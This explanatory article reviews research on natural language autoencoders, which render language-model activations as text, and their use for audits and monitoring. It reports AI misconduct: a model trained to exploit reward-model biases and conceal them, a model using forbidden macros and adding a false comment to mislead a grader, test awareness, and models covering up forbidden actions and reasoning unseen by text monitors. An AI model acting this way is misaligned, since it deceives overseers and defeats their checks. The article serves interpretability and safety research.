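### From a strange reply to faulty training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user mentioned vodka in an English message, and the model replied in Russian. The explanations had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in five conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. This led the team to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

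This is one of the most useful results in the paper because the explanations led to a fault that people could confirm and correct. It doesn't prove that every sentence about the user's nationality was true of the model, because a rough hint that the activations were related to Russian would have been enough to start the search.

In another case, the team gave Opus 4.6 a calculator that returned 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the calculator returned a result. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team didn't conclude that the model had planned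 to deceive anyone.

### Finding a hidden motive

The team also tested whether the explanations help an auditor. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models. The study listed 52 supposed biases in how these models grade answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. An AI agent then questioned Haiku to try to find the motive behind its odd behaviour.

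According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it. It could not search the training data in either case.

The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect the behaviours to their cause, and didn't help it find significantly more of them. By contrast, the introspection adapter reported 16 of the 52 behaviours on a similar model, but never their shared aim. An auditor might therefore benefit from using both.

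The agent didn't need the autoencoder when it could search the data that contained the invented study, because it often found the study almost immediately. The choice of layer also mattered. Text from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the graders' biases, while text from one for a later layer mentioned only individual behaviours.

The translator began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights already contained traces of the invented study. When it mentioned the study, it may have drawn partly on those weights rather than on the activation. This matters to someone who wants to know what the model was using at that moment, but not to an auditor who only wants to find the motive.

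In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether explanations reveal information that a model fails to report. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from explanations of its own activations than from the original text. The advantage may be limited to weaker models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

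### False claims in the explanations

The explanations often contain false statements about the text that the model has read. In the rhyme experiment, one quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split explanations into claims and check each one against the text. They found that:

- Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or exact quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the passage never mentions.
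- Claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared only once.
- Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims.
- The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved.

The team therefore looks for recurring themes in the explanations and confirms important findings by other means. This is sensible, but these measurements cover only claims about the text. Claims about what the model is doing with the text could have a higher or lower error rate, and they can't be checked by reading the text.

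Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by having an AI judge reward true ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. For example, one text advertised a Korean language event and mentioned Cornell gift cards. The ordinary autoencoder wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola. The autoencoder trained with the judge throughout described an "academic event" in a "likely university setting", which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative. Using the judge only at the end of training improved accuracy with a much smaller loss of detail.

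### Identifying a state without describing it

A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to find the activation again. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a philosophical paper by Šekrst and Geld, argues that it shows nothing more. With code, for example, the phrase "the first function in the file" would let anyone with the file find `average_age` and copy it perfectly, but the phrase doesn't mention ages or averages.

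Their own example is an explanation with two parts. The first part is that the activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words affected the reconstruction.

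Several results support this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar system by Chalnev whose explanations identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple classifiers trained on the same activations were better at sorting them into categories. Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly showed that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

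Bazzani and Mossing also found that the reconstruction can improve while the text becomes less useful. After early gains, further training made the explanations worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written, even though the reconstruction kept improving. The translator has limited space, so it may leave out details that help a human reader but do little to help the reconstructor.

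#### What the steering experiments add

The experiments with edited explanations provide a kind of evidence that the reconstruction score can't. If changing "reward" to "penalty" had not changed the model's answers, the team would have had reason to doubt the explanation. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence comes from steering the model and observing its behaviour. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a false word that led to the same activation.

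They also think the reward experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw. The team treats the result as evidence of what the model believed about the reward, but the edited activation might have acted like a new instruction in the prompt and produced the same response. The experiment shows that the activation influenced the choice, but not whether it should be called a belief.

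This seems a fair reading, and the weaker conclusion is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to stop a model from chasing rewards needs to know that information about the reward affects its answers, whether or not that information counts as a belief. But the steering experiments cover only a few sentences in a few explanations, and one of the experiments worked only half the time. They don't show that the thousands of other sentences an autoencoder writes are true.

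Bazzani and Mossing cite a broader test by Karvonen and colleagues with less encouraging results. It measured whether explanations help predict how a model's behaviour will change when someone edits the prompt. Autoencoders and several other activation-based methods gave no advantage over reading the conversation alone. Activations may contain little information about how the model would have responded to a different prompt.

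#### Claims that nobody can confirm

The objection matters most when a claim can't be checked independently. Anthropic uses autoencoders to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test, since it might behave differently in real use. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the explanations contained such signs in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

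Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this measure by rewriting test prompts to be more realistic, which made the signs less common or had no effect. Steering the model towards representing the situation as a test made the signs more common, and steering it the other way made them less common. The measure therefore responds to something relevant, but Šekrst and Geld reply that this could be artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, which would change in the same way. The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers examine, so they are more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognizes one.

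Šekrst and Geld suggest separating the parts of an explanation that identify an activation from the claims about what it does. Researchers could then test a claim by editing it:

1. If the edit doesn't change the reconstructed activation, the score provides no support for the claim, and readers should treat it as unverified.
2. If the edit does change it, researchers can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

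This would be too slow for every sentence, but it is practical for the few claims that a decision depends on. An independent reconstructor could provide another check, because one trained together with the translator may have adapted to patterns in the translator's output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from both kinds of reconstructor and evaluates each claim separately.

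### From a state to a computation

Even a true description of an activation leaves out how the network produced it and what the network will do with it. After `average_age` has gone through the ages 10, 20 and 30, its total is 50. "The total is 50" describes its state at that point exactly, but doesn't show that the function skipped the 10 or that it is about to divide by 3.

One way to get closer to the computation is to describe a change in activations instead of a single state. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) does this for fine-tuning. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. An autoencoder's description of the difference revealed the word for most of the models, and training the autoencoder on such differences improved its results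 on new ones. The descriptions show what fine-tuning added, but not how the model uses it.

Natural language transcoders describe the change that a stack of layers makes. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, subtracted the activation that enters the stack from the one that leaves it, and trained a translator and a reconstructor on the difference:

```
change = activation after the last layer of the stack
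         − activation before the first layer of the stack
```

Hao's first experiment used all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. For the warm start, another model wrote descriptions from the text and a list of possible next words that had become more or less likely between the start and end of the layers. The translator received only the change in the small model's internal state, which is 896 numbers.

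Training raised the FVE from 0.12 after the warm start to 0.50. Hao then checked 100 of the explanations in two ways. One check was whether the predicted continuation was plausible in context. The other was whether the explanation was right about which words the network had made more or less likely:

| | Right about the words | Wrong about the words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible continuation | 20 | 28 |
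| Implausible continuation | 28 | 24 |

Only 20 explanations passed both checks. The plausible explanations were not more accurate, since 42% of them were right about the words, compared with 54% of the implausible ones. With so few examples, that difference could be due to chance.

The transcoder did best when the text had few reasonable continuations, as it does after "ranks" in "ranks of 1A athletics". Its output often correctly indicated that a date or a name was coming but gave the wrong one. Because a word was among the final candidates, the output sometimes described the network as having made it more likely, when the network had actually made it less likely.

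A larger model might do better, and Hao plans to try one with 7 billion weights. But even an explanation that passes both checks gives only the overall effect of 24 layers. "It makes 'of' more likely" leaves out the steps in between. The short programs that researchers have extracted from small networks include those steps. Explaining one or two layers at a time would come closer to capturing them, but Hao started with the whole network because that seemed easier to describe.

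### How researchers use these tools now

The main users are people who investigate a model before its release. In one case during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions prohibited macros, a way of automating steps in a program. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The explanations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone could confirm that the line was false by reading the code, but the evidence for the motive came only from the autoencoder. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also found signs of reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

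The translator writes hundreds of tokens to explain a single one, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and translating the average. Averaging made it easier to detect that a model had invented a fact, because the signs were spread over the whole invented passage, but harder to find a secret word, because the signs were concentrated at one token.

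People outside Anthropic can try the method on two public models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a free demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. Lin and Chanin also gave the translator individual features from sparse autoencoders, and it sometimes wrote reasonable labels for them. They don't know why this works.

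Anthropic has recently given this kind of work a higher priority. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms and towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who monitor only its text could miss more. Another reason is that investigators want to know why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

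Lindsey thinks this unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. When Anthropic published natural language autoencoders in May, it considered them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training and was working to make them cheaper and more reliable.
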